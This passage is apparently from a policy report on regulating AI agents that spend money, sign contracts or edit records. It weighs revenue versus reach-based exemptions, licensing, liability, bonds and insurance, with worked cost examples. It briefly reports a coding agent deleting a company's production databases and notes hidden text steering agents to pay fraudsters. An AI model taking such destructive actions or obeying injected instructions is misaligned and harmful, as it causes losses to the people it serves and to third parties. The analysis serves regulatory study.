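A student's script uses an open-weight model to read the student's own bills, then pays them from an account that never holds more than $1,500. The student earns nothing from it, runs one copy and would bear nearly all of any loss. The script would be exempt under every test discussed so far. In the EU, the student might count as the system's provider as well as its user, and the exclusion for personal use covers only users. This would make little difference, because paying bills is not a high-risk use.

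The position changes slightly if three flatmates pay their rent into the same account. The student still earns nothing, but a mistake could now leave four people in arrears. It would be reasonable for the law to make the student pay the flatmates back, but absurd for it to require a permit.

Suppose a freelance designer who earns $60,000 a year uses an agent to sign client contracts. The AI Act would treat the designer as a professional from the start because the income is regular, though signing contracts is not a high-risk use. A revenue limit of $150,000, like the one for home kitchens in Texas, would exempt the designer.

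Neither figure is a good measure of the danger. For a $3,000 job, the agent might accept a clause that makes the designer liable for all the client's losses if the work is late. If the delay ruins a $300,000 product launch, the designer could lose five years' income. The client may suffer too, since a designer with no savings can't pay. The designer could avoid the problem by letting the agent sign only a standard contract that limits liability to the fee, and personally reading any other contract. An agent with that restriction should not need a permit.

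Suppose a volunteer develops a free agent, earns nothing from it, and sees it downloaded 200,000 times. One user in ten lets it shop, and each of those 20,000 people uses it to make one $200 purchase a week. If one purchase in a thousand is bad, 20 go wrong each week, at a cost of $4,000. A fault that affected every copy at once could cost $4 million in a week.

Any revenue threshold would exempt this agent, because its developer has no revenue. The AI Act's open-source exclusion would also exempt it, except from the transparency rules. The software runs on users' machines, so the developer might not be able to tell how many people have connected a bank account. Some users will also have changed the code, so testing the original would not show how their versions behave.

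**A company's agent buys supplies.** The furniture company from the earlier example has revenue of $5 million a year and lets its agent spend up to $20,000 a day. Any revenue test would require it to get a permit, and so would a test based on possible losses, because the company could lose $100,000 in a five-day week. If the company let the agent buy only stationery, with a limit of $200 a day, it could lose at most $1,000 a week, but the revenue test would still require a permit.

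### Counting revenue or counting effects

An effects test needs a number that works as weight does for drones. One candidate is the agent's weekly reach:

number of copies that can pay × the most each copy can spend in a week.

The table compares a revenue limit of $150,000 a year with a reach limit of $50,000 a week, assuming each copy of the free agent can spend up to $500 a week.

| Agent | Yearly revenue | Weekly reach | Revenue test | Effects test |
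|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's script | $0 | $1,500 | Exempt | Exempt |
| Freelancer's contract agent | $60,000 | No fixed limit | Exempt | Needs permission, unless each contract limits liability |
| Free agent with 20,000 paying copies | $0 | $10 million | Exempt | Needs permission |
| Company agent, $20,000 a day | $5 million | $100,000 | Needs permission | Needs permission |
| Company agent, $200 a day | $5 million | $1,000 | Needs permission | Exempt |

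The tests disagree about three of the five. In all three, the effects test gives the more sensible answer because it is based on the possible loss. It is also harder to avoid. A company could avoid a poorly written revenue test that counts only what users pay by giving its agent away and earning its money from the shops.

But revenue is much easier to check than reach. A company already reports its revenue to the tax authorities, whereas reach depends on settings that users can change at any time. Downloads are a poor substitute for reach because many people download software and never use it, and because they can be faked. The attackers on ClawHub inflated their download counts to make malicious skills look popular, and a rival could use the same trick to push a free project over a legal limit.

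Wallet providers and banks are better placed to count an agent's users, provided the agent identifies itself, because they could see how many accounts had connected it and what limit each account had set. Their count would miss agents that log in as their owner, and several wallet providers would have to combine their totals.

A reach limit would also be strict for popular software. To stay below $50,000 a week, the free agent would have to limit each of the 20,000 users who make payments through it to $2.50 a week. Almost any widely used agent that can make payments would need permission. That seems right, since a shared fault would affect all of its users together, but it means a volunteer could face the same test as Meta.

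Reach also measures only money, so for contracts and records the law would still need the separate triggers discussed earlier, such as uncapped liability or access to a land register.

### The case for a broad exemption

People learn how agents work by building them. OpenClaw started as a side project, and outside researchers learned a great deal from its problems about how agents fail. From the Reddit discussions alone, Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions for making it safer, such as giving an agent less access, isolating it from other files and requiring human approval. If each experiment had needed a permit, fewer people would have been able to make those suggestions.

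Fixed costs also favour large companies. The 30,000 trials in the earlier example would cost up to $66,000, not including the cost of writing the scenarios. That is less than a cent per user for Muse, which has 10 million users, but $132 per user for a project with 500. A strict rule could leave consumers with only two or three agents to choose from, all from companies that earn more when people buy more.

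A permit requirement for private use would also be hard to enforce. Regulators could not find every script that runs on a home computer. An open-weight model stays on the user's machine after its developer withdraws it, and a home-made agent can log in as its owner. The requirement would therefore mainly affect people honest enough to apply. This is a strong argument for exempting the student, but a weaker one for exempting the free agent, because its developer publishes it openly and a regulator could easily find it.

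### The case against

A small operator can cause a large loss if their software copies itself or many people run it. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from computer to computer and, because of a mistake, copied itself far more often than he intended. It infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, and estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million. Morris earned nothing from the program, ran it from a university computer and had no customers, so he would have counted as a hobbyist under most tests.

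Private users can also put other people at risk without knowing it. If an attacker takes over an exposed agent, its messages come from the owner's real account, so friends or customers have little reason to distrust them. The owner may not have enough money to compensate victims who sue, whereas a large company probably would.

A broad exemption might also attract providers who expect to fail the tests, since they have the most to gain from avoiding them. A careless provider could split one product among several small companies, or release it as free software and sell the add-ons. To prevent this, the law would have to count agents that share an owner or most of their code together when deciding whether they are exempt.

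### An exemption that ends when the agent grows

A reasonable exemption would cover an agent with low weekly reach that uses only the accounts of the person running it or of people who have knowingly agreed. The exemption would not cover changes to medical records or public registers, or contracts with unlimited liability. The owner would still have to pay for harm to others. An agent that writes to strangers would have to identify itself as software, much as home-made food sold in Texas must carry a label.

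Publishing the code should not require permission, because a programmer who posts a payment tool has not yet spent anybody's money. Permission would become necessary when wallet providers saw that the connected copies had passed the limit. Anyone could then pay for the test, including a charity, a company that used the software or the wallet providers. The permit would cover the unmodified version.

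A popular agent could outgrow its exemption before its developer had found an assessor. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. Cutting off every user at once would punish people who had done nothing wrong. Wallets could instead reduce each copy's limit to, say, $20 a week while the developer applied. With 20,000 paying copies, that would lower the most the agent could lose in a week from $10 million to $400,000.

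## Licensing compared with liability, bonds and insurance

An operator whose agent is exempt from the licence requirement would still have to pay for any harm it caused. Licensing larger operators means spending money to test some agents that would never hurt anyone, but liability alone does not make every operator careful enough, because some cannot pay and others never face a claim. Bonds, insurance and payment rules can partly solve these problems without a licence.

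### When liability is not enough

Liability sometimes works well even for small losses. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount in 2022. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. The customer knew whom to sue, the airline could easily pay, and the tribunal was cheap enough to use for a small claim.

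*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability with regulation on four grounds. The first is who knows more about the risk. A provider usually knows its own agent better than a regulator does, which is a reason to let it choose the safeguards and pay for its mistakes. The second is administrative cost, which also tends to favour liability because courts deal only with harm that has happened, whereas a permit system has to examine every applicant. The other two grounds favour regulation when those responsible could not pay for all the harm, or might escape a lawsuit because victims can't find them or have each lost too little to sue.

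*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates defendants who never reach court from "judgment-proof" ones, who can't pay. The two call for different remedies. If only one victim in four sues, a court could in principle restore the incentive to be careful by awarding four times the loss. But a larger award has no effect on a defendant who already can't pay the smaller one.

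| Problem | Payments | Records | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those responsible can't pay | A fault in a popular free agent could cost far more than its developer owns | A wrong dose could bankrupt a small developer, though a hospital is usually insured | A freelancer may owe more than they have saved |
| Victims can't find them | Rare with cards, common with cryptocurrency | The record may show only the login that the agent used | Rare in signed contracts, more likely in informal online sales |
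| Each loss is too small to sue over | Common, since many bad purchases cost $200 or less | Common for a changed shift or booking | Common in second-hand sales, rare in leases and supply contracts |

The case for requiring approval before deployment is strongest when agents modify records that strangers rely on. A shop worker whose shift an agent has changed may lose a day's wages without ever learning why, and a patient whose medical record it has changed may suffer an injury that compensation can't undo. The case is weakest for contracts between established companies, which know each other and have enough at stake to sue.

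Payments fall in between. In the earlier example of a product that makes 2,500 bad purchases a week, customers lose $26 million a year, but no single customer has much reason to hire a lawyer. A group lawsuit or a regulator's fine could address those losses without a licence. The risk that one shared fault might bankrupt the provider is a better reason to act beforehand.

### What occupational licensing costs

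Occupational licensing offers the best evidence of how permits affect a market. In *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger (2013) used a survey of about 2,500 American workers. About 29% needed a government licence, and they earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Customers presumably pay for at least part of this difference, although licensed workers may also be more skilled in ways the survey did not measure.

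*How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (Peter Blair and Bobby Chung, 2019) compared people on either side of state borders where only one state licensed an occupation. Licensing reduced the number of workers in the occupation by an average of 17–27%. People near the same border face similar job markets, so the border comparison is better evidence than a national one.

The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner and colleagues, 2016) studied American states that let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, do more without a doctor's supervision. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3–16%, with no detectable difference in infant deaths or malpractice insurance premiums. But *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) studied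 American states and cities that began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940, and found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

Many of those midwives had no formal training, and mothers could not easily judge which ones knew how to prevent infection. The nurse practitioners were already highly trained before the rules changed. A licence for agents would similarly help most where many agents are unsafe and users can't tell which.

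Licensing AI agents would probably have different drawbacks from licensing people. Every new hairdresser has to complete the training, but one test can cover millions of copies of an agent. A permit requirement would therefore probably keep out small developers more than it would raise prices.

### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that markets may need "a digital analog of occupational licensing". Agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure might have to undergo specialised training and use approved platforms that can monitor them. They suggest this partly because liability has limits. Courts seldom hold people responsible for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and a principal is normally bound only by what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Both limits are harder to apply when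 the instruction is as general as "go make $1 million". Hadfield and Koh leave open who should issue the licences.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, argues against licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. In Wheeler's experience, these licences kept out competitors and enriched their holders, who used their political influence to weaken the public duties attached to them. Licensing also didn't stop unlicensed broadcasters. The FCC shut down one pirate station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expects open-weight models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

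Wheeler was responding to a proposal to license the most powerful models. The comparison with radio only partly fits agents. The FCC has to turn applicants away because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, but a regulator could give a permit to every agent that passed the test. Large companies would still gain an advantage if the test was expensive, or if they helped to write it.

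Wheeler would prefer safety standards that apply to everyone and a new agency to enforce them, but one of his examples resembles a permit. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo emitted a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC limits on interference. The FCC did not tell its manufacturer how to design it. A pass mark for agents could similarly set a limit on wrong payments and let developers decide how to meet it.

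### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Payment law already divides many losses between customers and banks. British and American consumers usually get their money back after an unauthorised payment, less a small amount in some cases. It can be difficult to decide whether an agent's payment was unauthorised. Under American rules on electronic transfers, consumers generally lose this protection if they gave their card or password to the person who made the payment, unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule refers to a person, so it does not clearly cover software, but a bank could argue that the same principle applies.

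| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the agent's payment credential | The bank or card issuer, because the customer did not consent |
| The agent spends $320 despite a $300 limit set with the bank | Unsettled, but the customer has a good argument for a refund |
| The agent buys the wrong laptop within its limit | The customer, unless the shop takes it back or the agent provider pays |
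| Hidden text makes the agent pay a fraudster | Unsettled, because the fraudster deceived the software and not the customer |

Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) suggests that British regulators might build on their rules for "authorised push payment" fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The customer's bank must refund the money in most cases, up to £85,000. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund, which gives it a reason to find and close fraudsters' accounts.

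When an agent's error causes a loss, the agent's provider should probably pay a share too, since it is often best placed to prevent the error. Otherwise a provider such as Meta could save money on testing while banks paid for the resulting errors. Freshfields advises banks to consider sharing the risk with developers by contract until the rules are clearer, and warns that banks' losses could be large because agents can make payments so quickly.

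The British scheme covers fraud but not poor purchases. Extending it to every purchase that a customer regretted would encourage vague instructions and false claims. A narrower rule could require refunds when the agent broke a written limit or followed a third party's hidden instructions, both of which a good log could show.

### The case that existing safeguards are enough

Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, think legal scholars exaggerate the danger. An agent can buy something only if the shop's and bank's software cooperate, and that software already checks who is paying and whether they can afford it. They imagine an absent-minded historian who asks an agent to acquire any references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, the price a book about flies reached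 on Amazon in 2011. When the agent tries to buy it, the historian's card is declined.

Customers can also ask their bank to alert them to large purchases and dispute a charge afterwards. If an agent causes too many returns, shops and banks can refuse to deal with it, which gives its provider a reason to fix it. Developers also train models to avoid harmful actions, and Desai and Riedl would extend that training to the duty of loyalty that a human agent owes a principal. That duty could matter for Muse, since Meta plans to earn a fee when Muse completes a sale.

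Kolt, one of the scholars Desai and Riedl criticise, shares their doubt that the legal methods for controlling human agents will work on software. Kolt instead proposes governing AI agents through inclusivity, visibility and liability, which Desai and Riedl consider too vague for engineers to use.

A card with a $5,000 limit would stop an agent from buying the $24 million book, but not a $4,000 one. A chargeback works best when a seller failed to deliver or someone stole the card. If the historian's own agent ordered the book and the seller sent it, the seller has a good reason to contest the claim. Credit limits don't apply to changes to records, and a message accepting an offer doesn't pass through a bank.

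Desai and Riedl also acknowledge that OpenClaw can enter any command its owner could, which lets it bypass restrictions that depend on an agent not knowing about other services. Their argument supports requiring a light permit, or none, for small card purchases from established shops, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that an agent can safely edit a land register.

### Bonds and Werbach's three tiers

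Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, disagrees that existing law is enough. Before a court can apply the law of contract, agency or negligence, someone has to establish who is responsible for the agent, what it caused and what authority it had. For financial transactions and serious risks, there also has to be money to pay the victims. Werbach proposes a register with three tiers:

- **Basic registration** gives the agent a unique identifier.
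- **Standard registration** gives it a defined legal status, with legal protections that make registering worthwhile.
- **Full registration** also requires a surety bond and an agreed method of resolving disputes, written so that both people and software can read it.

With a surety bond, another company promises to pay victims up to a fixed amount if the operator doesn't, and can then claim the money back from the operator. Werbach would run the bond through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can release money when set conditions are met. That would suit a payment to the wrong account number, because software can verify the error. It would be less useful when an agent had edited a medical record, because a person would have to decide whether the edit caused the patient's injury.

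The incentives for registering include limited liability, which normally protects owners from losing more than they put in, although courts could still make them pay in cases of abuse. Offering limited liability without requiring a bond could make the problem of unpaid victims worse. Werbach expects the register to supply the information insurers need and thinks the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. But the operators most likely to cause harm would have little reason to join voluntarily unless banks and shops refused to deal with agents that had no bond.

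### Companies run by agents

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to be identifiable, and each action would need a digital certificate proving that the company had authorised it. If an A-corp's agent sold goods but never delivered them, the buyer could sue the company, and a court could seize the company's money or computing power.

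Under the proposal, ownership records show which people are behind an agent. When copies appear and vanish within seconds, it may be impossible to work out which of many cooperating programs did the harm. The proposal holds the whole A-corp responsible, so nobody has to count the programs.

Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing money to influence the agents themselves. Whatever its goal, an agent needs computing power, so it should avoid actions that could cost the company its assets. They also expect that agents in charge would give access only to agents they could rely on, and that badly run A-corps would go out of business. This is speculative, because nobody has shown that agents would respond to fines this way. Even if they did not, victims could still claim the company's assets, and its owners would still have something to lose.

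In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, written with Tyler Cowen, Pearson points out that the company bears the penalty, not whatever made the decision. The decision came from some combination of a model, instructions and memories, which might move to another company. The A-corp also needs a human owner of record, which an untethered agent lacks.

An A-corp may also own almost nothing. If it holds $1,000 and signs a contract worth $100,000, the other party would recover little by suing it. A minimum capital requirement would help, but Pearson warns that setting it too high would push agents towards less regulated channels. Banks that met their capital requirements still ran into trouble in 2008 because the rules missed some of their risks.

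Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for "automated companies" on 29 May 2026. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and use its assets to pay for harm its agents caused, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the inventors of the A-corp. The inventors support the duty to pay but criticise the bill for leaving out a digital register, secure credentials and disclosure of the owners, without which a victim might not know which company to sue. They would make registration compulsory in fields such as finance and healthcare, which would bring the A-corp close to a licence without a safety test.

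### Insurance for agents

Insurance could compensate victims when a small operator could not afford to. Insurers could also act as private regulators by charging less for an agent with a strict spending cap or refusing to cover one that failed a test. If the law made insurance compulsory, as it usually does for cars, an operator that no insurer accepted would have to stop using its agent.

For now, many American insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. One removes cover for injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" from general liability policies. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes some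 invasions of privacy, so it could affect a company whose agent revealed a customer's address. The third applies to injury and damage caused by products or completed work. A lawyer quoted in the article has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these exclusions.

Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. For payment agents, these exclusions matter more than those in general liability policies, which don't normally cover purely financial losses anyway. In Britain, by contrast, some insurers are adding explicit AI cover to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

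A company can also damage its own records. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted production databases at the software company PocketOS. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to show how hard it is to identify the right policy. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, so it would not normally pay to restore a company's own data. A cyber policy might, unless it covered only attacks by outsiders.

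Insurers' caution is understandable. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims, and that insurers have few past losses on which to base a price. If the errors of the product that loses $26 million in an average year were independent, an insurer could charge slightly more than that each year and be fairly confident of covering the claims. But if they all came from the checkout fault described earlier, claims could reach $500 million in a single week, or about 19 years of premiums.

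*AI exclusions are spreading* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million and plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the software-building platform Lovable has been certified under AIUC-1, a standard for agents. The certification comes with cover underwritten at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

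Unlike an ordinary private certifier, an insurer has a reason to want a demanding test, because it pays when a certified agent fails. But an insurer can also protect itself with a low coverage limit or broad exclusions, neither of which helps victims. A law that relied on insurance would have to set minimum cover.

### A developer with $20,000

Suppose a developer with $20,000 in savings runs an agent that pays bills for 200 sports clubs, and earns $12,000 a year from it before the costs below. Each year there is a 4% chance that an attacker will trick the agent into emptying the clubs' accounts, for a total loss of $500,000. Phoning suppliers to confirm new bank details would cut the chance to 1% and cost $3,000 a year.

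The calls are clearly worthwhile. They reduce the expected loss from $20,000 a year to $5,000, so they save $15,000 for $3,000. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for the loss even without having been careless, but can't pay more than $20,000. The calls therefore reduce the developer's own expected payment by only

(4% − 1%) × $20,000 = $600.

The developer saves money by not making them. Strict liability alone would be enough only if the developer had more than $100,000 to lose, since 3% of $100,000 is $3,000.

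A yearly test costing $2,000 could require the calls. A $200,000 surety bond could also encourage them, depending on how the surety sets its fee. The table excludes the surety's overheads and assumes the developer repays the surety as much as it can after a loss.

| Rule | Developer's expected yearly cost | Makes the calls? | Clubs' expected yearly loss before compensation | Compensation after a $500,000 loss |
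|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $800 | No | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Test that requires the calls, plus strict liability | $5,200 | Yes | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Bond, with a lower fee for making the calls | $5,000 | Yes | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Bond, with the same fee either way | $8,000 | No | $20,000 | $200,000 |

The two bonds differ because of whether the surety can check that the developer makes the calls. If it can, it can charge about $1,800 instead of $7,200. Otherwise, the developer has almost no reason to make them, and the bond compensates the clubs without making the agent safer. Shavell (2005) analyses the same problem for compulsory insurance and minimum assets. Requiring the developer to deposit $200,000 in cash would force it out of business, even though it earns more than the $8,000 a year that the calls and the remaining risk cost.

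An expensive test could do the same. The developer has $8,800 a year left after subtracting the cost of the calls and the remaining risk to their savings, so a test fee above that would make the business unprofitable. A company with $5 million would make the calls under strict liability alone, because the calls would save it $15,000 a year in expected claims. Even if the clubs recovered only half their losses in court, the calls would save the company $7,500 a year.
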